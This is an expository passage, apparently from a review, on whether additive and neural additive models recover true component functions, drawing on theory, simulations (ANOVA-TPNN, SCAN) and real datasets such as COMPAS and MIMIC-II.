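For an unrestricted function of d features, the best possible rate is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Bhattacharya, Fan and Mukherjee (2023) compare this rate with the additive rate in *Deep Neural Networks for Nonparametric Interaction Models with Diverging Dimension* and point out that in the additive case the number of features affects only the constant factor. With β = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 18 times as many cases for an additive model, about 32 times as many if the model also has pair terms, and more than 3,000 times as many for an unrestricted function of ten features.

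Stone and colleagues show where such rates come from. Divide each feature's range into pieces of width a and fit a polynomial on each piece, joined smoothly. The squared error is then of the order

a^(2β) + 1/(n·a^d)

where d is now the largest number of features in any one component, so d = 1 for a purely additive model. The first term is bias, which falls as the pieces get narrower. The second is variance, which rises because each piece contains fewer cases. The best width balances the two and gives the rate above. Their result covers each component as well as the whole fit, at the same rate, and it extends to logistic regression and several other outcome types. It applies to splines with pieces of preset width. The software that they describe in the same paper chooses the pieces from the data, and they keep the theory separate from it.

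A convergence rate omits the constant factor, which contains the effect of dependence between features. At r = 0.95, the component error can be 20 times the prediction error with a hundred cases and still 20 times with a million, though both errors are much smaller with a million.

### Doing as well as if the other components were known

Some results remove even the constant, at least in the limit. They compare an estimator with a hypothetical oracle that knows every component but one, subtracts the known ones from the outcome and smooths what remains. *The existence and asymptotic properties of a backfitting projection algorithm* (Mammen, Linton and Nielsen, 1999) proved that a modified form of backfitting has the same bias and variance as this oracle in large samples. Horowitz, Klemelä and Mammen report that earlier work had found that ordinary backfitting matches the oracle's variance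 but not its bias. They also cite other methods that match the oracle's performance, including a two-step procedure that Horowitz and Mammen published in 2004.

This holds for smooth curves even when the features are correlated, although it fails for straight lines. In the linear example, someone who knows the second slope can estimate the first with variance 1/n, while someone who doesn't know it gets 1/(n(1 − r²)), or about 10/n. A smooth curve has a source of error that a straight line lacks. To estimate the curve at one value of x₁, a smoother averages the cases in a narrow window around that value, and the noise in this small average dominates in large samples. Errors in the other curves also contribute, but they are averaged over all the values that the other features take within the window, so they largely cancel.

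For strongly correlated features, the oracle result probably applies only at sample sizes that few analysts will ever have. If the window holds a tenth of the cases, the noise in the average has a variance of about 10/n. Going by the linear example, not knowing the second component adds roughly 9/n at one standard deviation from the mean, which nearly doubles the variance. With β = 2, the best window width shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/5), so a window ten times narrower needs 100,000 times as many cases.

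### Selecting the right components

The rates so far take the list of features as given. With thousands of candidate features, the analyst also has to find the few that matter. Sparse additive models do this with a penalty on the size of each component, which sets many components to exactly zero. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that earlier versions typically add a second penalty on the complexity of each curve, and that the combination is often hard to compute. Their alternative fits neural networks with the size penalty alone, drops every component below a threshold and refits the rest. They prove that it reaches the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for the prediction as a whole. When there are fewer features than cases, their theory assumes an upper bound on the density but no lower bound. This is enough for good prediction, but without a lower bound the inequality doesn't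 limit the errors of separate curves.

Selection consistency is the guarantee that the probability of choosing exactly the right components tends to 1 as the sample grows. Park and colleagues prove it for SCAN, a neural model whose building blocks learn which features to combine. They first establish a prediction rate, under three main assumptions:

- The true function is a sum of bounded components that each use at most d features, and no component jumps.
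- Very large outcomes are extremely rare.
- Training finds the network with the smallest squared error among all networks of a given size, which grows with the sample.

The squared error then shrinks at the best possible rate for functions of d features, apart from a logarithmic factor. The selection result also assumes the density condition, with a positive lower bound and a finite upper bound. The analyst converts the fitted model to sum-to-zero form and keeps the components whose size exceeds a threshold. The threshold must go to zero more slowly than the prediction error, so that true components eventually exceed it and spurious ones eventually fall below it.

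The argument needs only the prediction rate and the density condition so, as Park and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds for any other estimator with such a rate. Selection here follows from accurate prediction, through the same mechanism as in the inequality. The third assumption is the doubtful one, since gradient descent can stop at a network much worse than the best one. Park and colleagues list neither a convergence rate nor a selection guarantee for NAMs and EBMs, the models most people use.

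Hung, Lin and Calhoun (2025), in *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions*, avoid the difficulty with training. They assume that the true function is the sum of a few single-feature effects and one joint term. A sparse additive model first screens the features, and a second penalised regression separates single-feature effects from pair effects among the remaining features. Neural networks then estimate the curves. The selection theorem depends only on the first two stages, which are convex problems that a computer can solve reliably.

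However, the screening stage can detect a feature in an interaction only if the average of the joint term changes with that feature, which Hung and colleagues call a footprint. They prove that the footprint disappears exactly when the joint term has no single-feature part for that feature, as with a product of independent, centred features or with exclusive-or. They consider such symmetry rare in practice. That is plausible for observational data, but an experiment that assigns two treatments independently, each to half the participants, creates exactly this symmetry. Even when the symmetry is only approximate, finding a footprint may take a very large sample. For the product of two independent features with variance 1 and means of 0.1, each footprint has a hundredth of the interaction's variance.

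### When the process is not additive

Few real processes are exactly additive, and an additive model fitted to any other process still converges to something. Stone defines it as the closest additive approximation, the sum of centred components with the smallest expected squared distance from the true function. Xu, Chen and Lafferty (2014), in *Faithful Variable Screening for High-Dimensional Convex Regression*, write out the condition that its components satisfy:

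fₖ*(xₖ) = E[f(X) − the other components | xₖ] − E[f(X)]

This is the backfitting step with unlimited data. When the features are independent, the other curves drop out, and fₖ* is the single-feature component under the sum-to-zero condition, with each feature's own distribution as the reference.

Such a curve can be flat for a feature that matters. If f = x₁x₂ and the features are independent with mean zero, averaging over x₂ gives zero for every value of x₁, and vice versa. Both components are therefore flat, and even with unlimited data the additive model predicts zero for every input. Xu and colleagues use the same function with x₁ uniform on [−1, 1] and x₂ uniform on [0, 1]. The curve for x₁ is a line with slope 1/2, while the curve for x₂ is flat, although x₂ determines how steep the effect of x₁ is.

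An additive model can also show an effect for a feature that plays no part in producing the outcome. Suppose the outcome is again x₁x₂, and a third feature equals x₁x₂ in the data. The model can then predict perfectly using the third feature alone.

Xu and colleagues call a function additively faithful if a flat component in its closest additive approximation always means that the function does not depend on that feature. "Faithful" here concerns the process behind the data, not whether an explanation matches a model. They prove that every convex, twice-differentiable function is additively faithful if the features' joint density is positive throughout a box and satisfies "boundary flatness", which means that at either end of a feature's range, a small change in that feature leaves the distribution of the others unchanged to first and second order. Independent features always satisfy boundary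 flatness.

The proof starts from a flat component for xₖ and looks at one end of its range.

1. Because the component is flat, its second derivative is zero. Boundary flatness turns this into a statement about f: at that end, the curvature of f in xₖ, averaged over the other features, is zero.
2. A convex function never has negative curvature, so an average of zero means zero curvature at every setting of the other features.
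3. Convexity then also rules out any interaction there. The matrix of second derivatives cannot have a zero on its diagonal without zeros in the rest of that row, so the slope in xₖ is the same at every setting of the others.
4. The average slope is zero, again because the component is flat, so the slope is zero everywhere at that end.
5. The same holds at the other end. The slope of a convex function cannot fall as xₖ increases, and if it is zero at both ends it is zero in between.

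The theorem fails for normal distributions, which violate boundary flatness. The paper's counterexample is the convex function f = 1.6x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + 5x₂², with two standard normal features whose correlation is −0.5. The closest additive approximation is a constant plus 3.4x₂², so the curve for x₁ is exactly flat. This additive model accounts for 76% of the variance in f, and an analyst could easily accept this fit and conclude that x₁ is irrelevant.

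Mixing in a tiny share of a uniform distribution, as Xu and colleagues do, restores the theorem's conditions, and the curve for x₁ is then no longer flat. But the theorem rules out only exact zeros, and the curve is still so nearly flat that its effect would be hard to detect in a finite sample.

For samples, they propose a two-stage screen, because the closest additive approximation to a convex function may have concave components. The first stage fits convex components. The second fits a concave curve to the residuals for each feature whose convex component is zero, and the procedure discards a feature only if both fits are zero. They prove a finite-sample guarantee that the screen selects exactly the relevant features with high probability, provided these are independent of the irrelevant ones, the noise has light tails and each relevant feature has a strong enough effect. The number of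 candidate features can grow almost exponentially with the number of cases, n, but the number of relevant features must grow more slowly than n^(4/25), which is only about 9 when n is one million.

### Products instead of sums

Convexity is a lot to assume about most outcomes. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, propose giving up the sum of single-feature functions instead. Their model adds up several stages, each the difference of two products:

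λ₊ × m₊₁(x₁) × … × m₊ₚ(xₚ) − λ₋ × m₋₁(x₁) × … × m₋ₚ(xₚ)

Every factor is a positive function of one feature, so raising a factor's value always increases the product it belongs to. The algorithm fits each stage to the residuals of the earlier stages and then re-estimates the weights λ of all stages together.

Their argument concerns partial dependence, the average prediction when one feature is fixed at a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. For a single product, averaging over the other features multiplies the remaining factor by a constant, so the curve keeps the factor's exact shape, which an average over a general interaction would not. They illustrate the problem with three independent features and the outcome x₁²x₂(1 + x₃) plus noise, where x₃ averages −1. At x₂ = −1, the outcome falls with x₁² when x₃ is 0 and rises with x₁² when x₃ is −2. These effects cancel on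 average, so every model they fitted, including their own, had an almost flat partial dependence curve for x₁. The curves for the separate products still showed the quadratic effect. An additive model would converge to −(1 + x₃), which accounts for a tenth of the variance, and its curves for x₁ and x₂ would be flat.

Models based on products also predict well on some real data. Among the interpretable models Liu and Hiabu compared on 27 benchmark datasets, theirs was the most accurate on 5, an EBM on another 5, and an older method based on products on 13. On a dataset about social mobility, where the effects are known to multiply, their model's typical error was 9.5, compared with 20.2 for the EBM. The EBM was slightly more accurate on Californian house prices. Each comparison used a single split into training and test data, so the close results could change with another split.

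Like a sum of components, a product of factors can predict well even if the factors are not the true ones. Suppose the data fill two squares, one where both features are negative and one where both are positive. In the first square, one can double the factor for x₁ and halve the factor for x₂ without changing any prediction in either square. On a logarithmic scale, this adds a constant to one component and subtracts it from the other, which is the same ambiguity that additive components have in clustered data. Noise adds further ambiguity, because different sets of factors can fit almost equally well. When Liu and Hiabu refitted one stage on resampled data, they found two distinct versions of the factors, and their algorithm keeps the version closest to a chosen reference fit. They warn against treating the factors as "uniquely recoverable objects". There are also more curves to read, since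 ten stages can produce twenty for every feature.

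## Simulations in which the true component functions are known

In a simulation, the investigator chooses the true components, draws values for the features, computes the outcome and adds noise. The fitting method is given only the features and the noisy outcome. The investigator then puts the fitted and true components into the same form, for example by imposing the sum-to-zero condition on both, and compares them.

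### How to score a fit

The most direct measure is the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one. The studies below mostly show this comparison in a plot, and their published numbers measure something coarser.

Several of these studies measure whether a method finds the active components, meaning those present in the true function. Researchers rank the fitted components by an importance score, such as average absolute value. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen active component ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores 0.5 on average. A perfect score doesn't establish that the method recovered the component functions, because a component can rank high even if its fitted shape is wrong, such as a falling line where the true function is a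 rising one.

Another measure is stability across retraining. In *Tensor Product Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA Model*, Park and colleagues fit a model to ten random training samples. At each of a fixed set of inputs, they take the ten values f¹ to f¹⁰ of a component, with mean f̄, and compute

Σ (fᵏ − f̄)² / Σ (fᵏ)²

They average this ratio over the inputs and combine the results for all components. The score is 0 if the ten curves coincide, and it can't exceed 1. At a score of 0.01, the spread is about a tenth of the curve's height. The measure can be used on real data because it doesn't need the true components. However, a method that produces the same wrong curve every time also scores 0.

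### ANOVA-TPNN: building in the sum-to-zero condition

Purification imposes the sum-to-zero condition on a finished model. The model that Park and colleagues propose, ANOVA-TPNN, satisfies it throughout training. Its building block for one feature is

φ(x) = 1 − s(x) + c·s(x), with c = −(1 − η)/η

Here s is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and η is the average of s over the feature's reference distribution. The average of φ is therefore (1 − η) + cη, which is zero wherever the step is placed. For example, if 20% of cases lie above a sharp step, φ equals 1 for the other 80% and −4 for the 20%. A single-feature component is a weighted sum of such units. For a pair term, each unit is the product of a unit in x₁ and a unit in x₂, so averaging over either feature gives zero at every value of the other. Gradient descent can then adjust the position, width and weight of every step without violating the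 zero-average condition.

Park and colleagues prove that, even with the constraint, enough units can approximate any component that satisfies the condition and has limited steepness. With K units, their error bound shrinks roughly as 1/K for a single feature and 1/√K for a pair. Because c becomes very large in magnitude when very few cases lie beyond a step (−999 if the share is 0.1%), they first replace each feature's values with ranks.

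To test component selection, they generated 15,000 cases from each of three functions, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 5. The first was

10x₁ + 10x₂ + 20(x₃ − 0.3)(x₃ − 0.6) + 20x₄ + 5x₅ + 10 sin(πx₁x₂)

with five independent features, uniform between 0 and 1. The other two functions had ten features and more interactions. The rivals were a NAM and a neural basis model (NBM), in which the components share a set of basis functions. All three models had pair terms.

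| Function | Measure | ANOVA-TPNN | NAM | NBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | AUROC for components | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.522 |
| First | Typical prediction error | 3.483 | 3.474 | 3.511 |
| Second | AUROC for components | 0.943 | 0.311 | 0.481 |
| Second | Typical prediction error | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Third | AUROC for components | 0.956 | 0.381 | 0.477 |
| Third | Typical prediction error | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

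The NAM had the lowest prediction error on the first function but ranked the components worst. The NBM predicted best on the other two but ranked the components no better than chance. Choosing the model with the lowest test error would therefore not have selected the one that found the right components for any of the three functions.

An AUROC of 0.330 is worse than guessing, but it may reflect how the NAM divided effects among its components rather than a failure to detect which features matter. In the first function, all five single-feature components are active, but only one of the ten possible pairs is. Unconstrained pair terms can absorb single-feature effects, and an inactive pair that has absorbed one may outrank an active single feature. Park and colleagues appear to have ranked the rivals' components as trained, without purifying them. They suspected the same absorption on Californian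 house prices, where some of the NAM's single-feature components came out flat.

They then measured stability on nine real datasets, for models with single-feature components only and for models that also had pair terms.

| Dataset | ANOVA-TPNN | ANOVA-TPNN, pairs | NAM | NAM, pairs | NBM | NBM, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.045 | 0.071 | 0.039 | 0.075 |
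| Wine quality | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Online news | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.072 | 0.054 | 0.072 |
| Abalone | 0.008 | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.038 |
| Credit risk | 0.035 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.089 | 0.046 | 0.075 |
| Customer churn | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.027 | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.080 |
| Card fraud | 0.021 | 0.036 | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.025 | 0.053 |
| Letter images | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.075 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
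| Dry beans | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0.074 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.081 |

ANOVA-TPNN was the most stable in 17 of the 18 comparisons, and it lost little accuracy. With pair terms, it tied with boosted trees for the best average rank among ten models. But nobody knows the true components in these datasets, and less flexible curves also vary less from fit to fit, so the stability doesn't show that ANOVA-TPNN recovered them.

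Two further experiments help separate the effect of the constraint from that of the architecture. In the first, removing the constraint from ANOVA-TPNN multiplied its stability score by 1.5 on house prices and 2.55 on wine quality. With pair terms, the factors were 1.69 and 1.30. In the second, Park and colleagues converted the competing models' components to sum-to-zero form after training. The score for latitude in the house-price data was then 0.067 for the NAM and 0.104 for the NBM, compared with 0.006 for ANOVA-TPNN. After conversion, each fitted function has only one set of components, so the remaining variation must come from the functions themselves. Park and colleagues attribute it to the instability of deep networks.

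Even ANOVA-TPNN can produce an implausible curve. One fit classified photographs of celebrities as male or female from attributes that another network had detected, and in it both "no beard" and "wearing lipstick" made "male" more likely. Forcing these and several other components to slope in the expected direction lowered accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.4%.

Park and colleagues also use the model as a post-hoc explainer. They fit it to the predictions of boosted trees and compute Shapley values from its components, dividing each component's value equally among its features. They compare the results for three wines with those of Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values, and report that the signs are the same, but 3 of the 33 signs in their published numbers differ, all for small contributions. Their Shapley values also describe the fitted model, which only approximates the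 trees.

### SCAN: learning which features to combine

ANOVA-TPNN needs a list of components before training starts, and 700 features already form about 245,000 pairs. Park and colleagues designed SCAN to find the list during training. SCAN adds up the outputs of hundreds of blocks. Each block takes a weighted average of smooth step functions, one per feature, and passes it through an S-shaped curve. A setting called the temperature controls how concentrated the weights are. Training starts at a high temperature, where every block uses nearly all the features, and lowers it until each block relies on a few. Another set of parameters, shared by all blocks, lets the whole model discard a feature.

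After training, SCAN drops every weight below 0.01. The features left in a block form its feature set, and SCAN sums blocks with the same set into one component. To make the components unique, it then applies the inclusion-exclusion formula, but only for the feature sets it has found and their subsets. This takes a few seconds with 100 features.

The gradual cooling and the shared parameters help SCAN a great deal when most features are irrelevant. In Madelon, an artificial classification dataset, only 20 of 500 features are relevant, and they affect the class through interactions. SCAN's classification AUROC was 0.656 at a fixed temperature, 0.785 with cooling, and 0.895 with cooling and the shared parameters. Boosted trees scored 0.894.

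For component selection, Park and colleagues used three functions of up to ten features and added 40 irrelevant ones. They computed the AUROC separately for single features, pairs and triples. On the first function, the scores were as follows. (NODE-GAM builds its components from trees that a computer can train by gradient descent.)

| Model | Single features | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
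| NAM | 0.528 | 0.508 | – |
| NBM | 0.737 | 0.739 | – |
| ANOVA-TPNN | 0.949 | 0.893 | – |
| NODE-GAM | 0.954 | 0.805 | – |
| EBM | 0.930 | 0.805 | – |
| SCAN | 0.983 | 0.927 | 0.937 |

SCAN also had the highest scores on the other two functions, ranging from 0.81 to 1.00. On the first function, its largest feature sets averaged five features, close to the true maximum of four, whereas single trees in a boosted model used as many as 37 of the 50 features.

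However, the irrelevant features make pairs and triples much easier to rank. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 1,180 include at least one of the 40 added features. A method that identified the features the function uses but guessed which of them interact would have an AUROC of about 0.99 for pairs. When Park and colleagues ran SCAN on the first function without the added features, its AUROC fell to 0.732 for pairs and 0.590 for triples. SCAN is therefore moderately good at finding which pairs of relevant features interact, but little better than chance at finding which triples do.

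SCAN predicts well. Its typical error on house prices was 0.471, compared with 0.473 for an EBM and 0.452 for boosted trees, and it was the most accurate of the additive models with interactions on three of four regression datasets. The exception was wine quality, where the EBM's error was 0.663 and SCAN's was 0.690. Park and colleagues also trained SCAN on 12,502 gene-expression measurements from 306 breast cancer patients to predict whether chemotherapy would eliminate the tumour. On 182 patients from another cohort, its AUROC was 0.726, against 0.714 for the EBM, a gap smaller than the spread between training runs. The fitted model has 61 components, which can't be checked against the true functions because those are unknown.

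### Why the same models score differently in the two papers

The ANOVA-TPNN and SCAN papers report quite different scores for the three models they have in common. On the "first function", the NAM has an AUROC of 0.330 in the ANOVA-TPNN paper but 0.528 and 0.508 in the SCAN paper. ANOVA-TPNN has 1.000 in the first paper and 0.949 and 0.893 in the second.

The first function in the SCAN paper is a modified version of the second function in the ANOVA-TPNN paper. The SCAN paper also adds irrelevant features and measures importance by the root mean square instead of the average absolute value. Probably the most important difference for the NAM is that the earlier AUROC pools single features and pairs, while the later one ranks each kind separately. Only the pooled ranking allows an inactive pair that has absorbed a single-feature effect to outrank active single features. The NAM's AUROC rises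 from about 0.33 to about 0.5, which fits this explanation, but too many other things differ between the papers to prove it.

### Counterexamples with dependent features

All the features in these test functions are independent, so concurvity cannot arise. Zhang and colleagues study two simulated cases with strongly dependent features.

The first is the case described earlier, in which NAMs with one wrong feature predicted almost as well as NAMs with the three right ones. It has seven features, X₁ to X₇. X₅ is the square of X₃ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the outcome is

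Y = 2X₁² + X₅³ + 2 sin(X₆) + noise

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The typical error was 0.528 for {X₁, X₅, X₆}, the features in this formula, and 0.539 for {X₁, X₃, X₆}, where the curve for X₃ imitates X₃⁶. NAMs with all seven features had the lowest error, 0.521, although four of the seven have no direct effect.

More data would hardly widen the gap. Replacing X₅ with X₃ loses only the small noise in X₅, so even with perfectly fitted curves the typical error would rise just from 0.500 to about 0.5025. It would take about 1,600 test cases for that difference to reach two standard errors. The NAMs' fitting errors were considerably larger than this difference.

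The second case tests the penalty that Siems and colleagues proposed to reduce concurvity. The penalty is the average absolute correlation between the components fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ) over all pairs of features, computed on each batch during training. The training loss includes this penalty multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ makes the components less correlated but can reduce accuracy, so the analyst plots accuracy against correlation and picks a compromise. Zhang and colleagues write that Siems and colleagues treat low correlation as a proxy for interpretability and report that a well-chosen λ stabilises the fitted model without much loss of accuracy.

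Zhang and colleagues dispute the last step. They trained NAMs on

min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

with two normally distributed features whose correlation was 0.9. As λ increased, the fitted curves became less correlated, but they still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, as a variable and its absolute value can. It therefore remained hard to tell what each feature contributed. Zhang and colleagues suggest penalising a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

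The example reveals a further problem with the penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe the individual effects as the falling lines −0.1x₁ and −0.1x₂, but that is only one way to divide up the function. It also equals

0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂ − |x₁ − x₂|/2

and its closest additive approximation is almost exactly the two rising lines, which account for 97% of the variance. These lines have a correlation of 0.9, which is just what the penalty discourages. One way to avoid the penalty is to make the curve for x₂ completely flat and steepen the other to 0.76x₁. This loses only about 5% of the variance, but it wrongly implies that x₂ has no effect. When the true components are themselves correlated, a penalty on correlation can make recovery worse.

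### Corrupted outcomes and reversed effects

A few extreme outcomes can also pull the fitted curves away from the true ones. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta Additive Model*, address this with a small neural network that gives each training case a weight based on its current error. They train this network so that the weighted additive model predicts well on a separate set of clean cases.

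One simulation tested the Meta Additive Model on 200 cases with eight active features, whose curves were known, and 92 irrelevant ones. Under heavy-tailed noise (a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom), the model classified every feature correctly as active or irrelevant, and its mean squared error was 0.029. An ordinary sparse additive model classified 98.8% of features correctly and had an error of 0.094. When a fifth of the outcomes were shifted up by 20, the ordinary model classified only 58.8% of features correctly, while the Meta Additive Model still got all of them right.

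An earlier robust method, which also reweights cases, matched those perfect selection scores under both kinds of noise, but its prediction errors were slightly larger (0.037 and 0.019, compared with 0.029 and 0.015). The new method also had the advantage of learning its weights from clean data, and an analyst with real data may not know which cases are clean. These scores measure selection and prediction, not how close the eight fitted curves came to the true ones.

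In *Neural Additive Experts*, Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026) plot the curves and compare them directly. They generated 10,000 cases from x₁ − 1/2 + sin(4πx₁) plus a little noise, and a NAM recovered the sine wave accurately. They then added a feature x₂, equal to −1 or 1 at random, which turned the wave upside down in half the cases. The NAM's curve for x₁ became almost a straight line.

Xiong and colleagues count this as a failure. The line does predict poorly, accounting for only about 14% of the variance in the true function, but it is nearly perfect as a single-feature component. Averaging over x₂ cancels the two waves and leaves x₁ − 1/2, so the whole wave belongs to the interaction. Their alternative gives each feature several curves and mixes them according to the values of the other features. In the plot for x₁, the highest and lowest of these curves enclose both waves. This shows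 that the effect of x₁ varies, but x₁ alone no longer determines its contribution.

### What the designer chooses

The designer of a simulation chooses how the features depend on one another, how much noise there is, which functions to recover and how to score the results. Park and colleagues took most of their functions from earlier work on detecting interactions rather than inventing them to suit their models. But independent features, thousands of cases and a strong signal are favourable conditions for almost any method. SCAN's result for triples can be 0.937 or 0.590, depending on how many irrelevant features the data include.

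Failures in simulations are more informative than successes. One clear counterexample refutes the claim that an accurate additive model must have the right components, whereas a success shows only that a method can recover components under conditions like those in the test. With real data, nobody can fully check whether those conditions hold. Semi-synthetic tests, which take the features from a real dataset and simulate only the outcome, at least make the dependence between features realistic.

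## Real datasets on which equally accurate models draw different curves

The true components behind real outcomes are unknown, but researchers can fit several additive models to the same data and compare their curves. If two models predict equally well but one model's curve for a feature rises where the other's is flat, they cannot both be right about the process, and their test scores give no reason to prefer either.

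Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted nine kinds of additive model without pair terms to ten classification datasets, ranging from 457 heart patients to 284,807 card transactions. Of the four methods most relevant here, two use boosted trees: the EBM, which takes the features in turn, and XGB, which uses the XGBoost library with one split per tree and picks whichever feature helps most at each step. The third uses cubic splines. The fourth, the fused-lasso additive model (FLAM), gives every observed value of a feature its own weight and penalises the absolute differences between neighbouring weights. The penalty makes many of these differences exactly zero, so a FLAM curve consists of flat stretches with a few jumps.

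The AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Its average over the ten datasets was 86.6% for the EBM and XGB, 86.5% for splines and 86.4% for FLAM. Boosted trees that could combine features also reached 86.6%.

### Race in the COMPAS data

One of the datasets covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and records whether they reoffended. Race had a clear effect in FLAM and a strong one in splines, but almost none in a variant of the EBM that always grows its next tree on the most useful feature ("best-first"). The three models' AUROCs were 74.2, 74.3 and 74.5, with a spread of about 1.5 points between runs. FLAM's curve for length of stay was flat, while the spline curve rose steeply. Chang and colleagues attribute the rise to overconfident extrapolation where there are few cases.

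Race may still be related to reoffending in these data, even though its curve is flat. When features are correlated, a model can attribute much of the effect of one to the others, and a best-first procedure tends to attribute it to the strongest feature. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend methods that spread effects over many features, so that an auditor can see a possible bias and investigate it. This is sensible for detecting a possible bias, but the size of the race effect in such a model also depends on how the method divided effects among the features, so it doesn't measure the bias.

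They also argue that models relying on few features serve small groups badly, but the evidence from COMPAS is thin. The best-first EBM's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall and 6.5% higher for Asian defendants, but 2.3% lower for Native Americans. The dataset contains only 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants. If the losses come from the study's usual 15% test splits, each split had about five Asian and two Native American defendants.

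The census data on 32,561 people's incomes are more convincing. Removing sex from the EBM raised its loss by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. The best-first version's loss was 19% higher for the 271 people in the "other" racial category, but it was also 5.3% higher overall, so by this measure the two models were not equally accurate.

### Dips in the intensive-care curves

Another dataset, MIMIC-II, describes 24,508 intensive-care patients, of whom about 12% died. One feature is the P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Risk should fall steadily as the ratio rises, but the EBM and FLAM curves had a sharp, narrow dip at 332. The spline curve had no such dip but bent downwards across the whole range from 300 to 600, understating the risk for patients there. The EBM and FLAM each had an AUROC of 83.4, and the spline model had 82.8.

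The dip comes from filling in missing ratios with the average. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, explain that clinicians often skip the measurement when a patient's blood oxygen seems good. In MIMIC-II, 60% of patients had no recorded ratio, so most patients listed at the average were relatively healthy people who had never been measured. The curve describes the file correctly, but it gives a dangerously low risk to a patient whose ratio really is 332.

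Clinicians' judgements fit this account. *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) compared clinicians' risk estimates with actual mortality for groups of intensive-care patients defined by simple rules. The typical P/F ratio was 332.6 in each of the five groups where clinicians overestimated the risk most, which would be unlikely unless that number stood for missing measurements.

Chen and colleagues turned the pattern into an automatic check that reports unusually sharp bends in the EBM curves when they fall at a feature's average. It flagged 4 of the 13 continuous features in MIMIC-II. They also tried more elaborate ways of filling in missing values, using random forests and similar patients. For the P/F ratio these did more harm, because they distorted the curve between 0 and 800 rather than at one point. These methods also added small spikes to the EBM's curve for urea. A smooth model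 would not have shown the spikes, but an EBM can reproduce sharp changes, including accidental ones.

Blood pressure is a harder case. The curves from both kinds of boosted trees dipped near systolic pressures of 175, 200 and 225, while those from splines and FLAM did not. Chang and colleagues suggest that doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds, which lowers the patients' risk. This explanation is plausible, but they do not check it against treatment records, and one of their simulations gives a reason to doubt it.

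### Measuring recovery without the true curves

Chang and colleagues used statistical bias as a proxy for how well each method captures the real patterns. They held out 15% of a dataset, drew five random halves of the rest, fitted each method to each half and averaged its five predictions. Averaging removes most of the variance, so the remaining error on the held-out cases is mainly noise plus bias. The noise is the same for every method, so ranking the methods by this error roughly ranks them by bias. XGB had the lowest bias, followed by FLAM, and splines and the EBM had more.

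This proxy tests only the sum of the curves, so it can miss errors in the individual curves. The heating-bill model that relied on the energy certificate had little bias, although both of its curves were wrong.

Their semi-synthetic test measures how well each method recovers known curves. They fit one additive model to a real dataset, treat the model's curves as the truth, and use it to generate new outcomes for the same cases. They then fit every method to the new outcomes. Six datasets and five generating models (EBM, XGB, FLAM, splines and logistic regression) gave thirty tests.

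For each test, they measured the average absolute distance between the fitted and true curves and rescaled it so that the best of eight methods scored 100 and the worst 0. A method's score on a dataset is its lowest over the five generators. They also ranked the methods by accuracy and by recovery in each test and counted how many places each method fell from its accuracy rank to its recovery rank, recording zero if it didn't fall.

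| Method | AUROC, ten real datasets | Worst-case recovery | Places lost from accuracy to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 86.4 | 53.8 | 0.50 |
| XGB | 86.6 | 52.2 | 0.62 |
| EBM | 86.6 | 38.1 | 0.47 |
| Splines | 86.5 | 35.1 | 1.22 |
| Best-first EBM | 86.2 | 22.8 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 85.3 | 20.3 | 0.63 |

Choosing by test score was therefore most misleading for splines, especially when the true curves had jumps. A method that is poor at both accuracy and recovery also loses few places, so a small number in the last column doesn't necessarily mean the method is good. Logistic regression, which can only draw straight lines, loses about as many places as XGB.

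The test mainly showed that each method recovers its own kind of curve best. Splines followed a spline-generated curve for blood pressure closely and a FLAM-generated one badly, and FLAM did the reverse. Even when the true curve was smooth, the EBM and XGB curves jumped at 225 and dropped at 175. Doctors' decisions could not have caused these changes, because a smooth formula generated the outcomes. The changes are at two of the three pressures where the trees' curves dipped in the real data, so those dips may be at least partly artefacts of the method.

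This makes the worst-case scores sensitive to the choice of generators. Three of the five generators (EBM, XGB and FLAM) produce step-shaped curves, which puts splines at a disadvantage. Even so, splines scored higher than the EBM on four of the six datasets. The EBM has a higher average only because of the pneumonia data, where it scored 40.0 and splines scored 3.6. Without that dataset, splines average 41.4 and the EBM averages 37.7.

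Chang and colleagues conclude that tree-based models are the most trustworthy, and Zhang and colleagues repeat this in their review. The conclusion comes from adding up each model's ranks on six properties, which gives the EBM 12.5, XGB 13, FLAM 17 and splines 22 (lower is better). One property is detecting anomalies, where the disputed blood-pressure dips count in the trees' favour. Another is using many features, which helps with auditing but is weak evidence of recovery. On bias and worst-case recovery alone, XGB totals 2.5, FLAM 3.5, and the EBM and splines 7 each. FLAM comes first if the gap between accuracy and recovery is also counted. The study left out small datasets, where Chang and colleagues concede that a preference for smooth curves might help.

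### The Rashomon set

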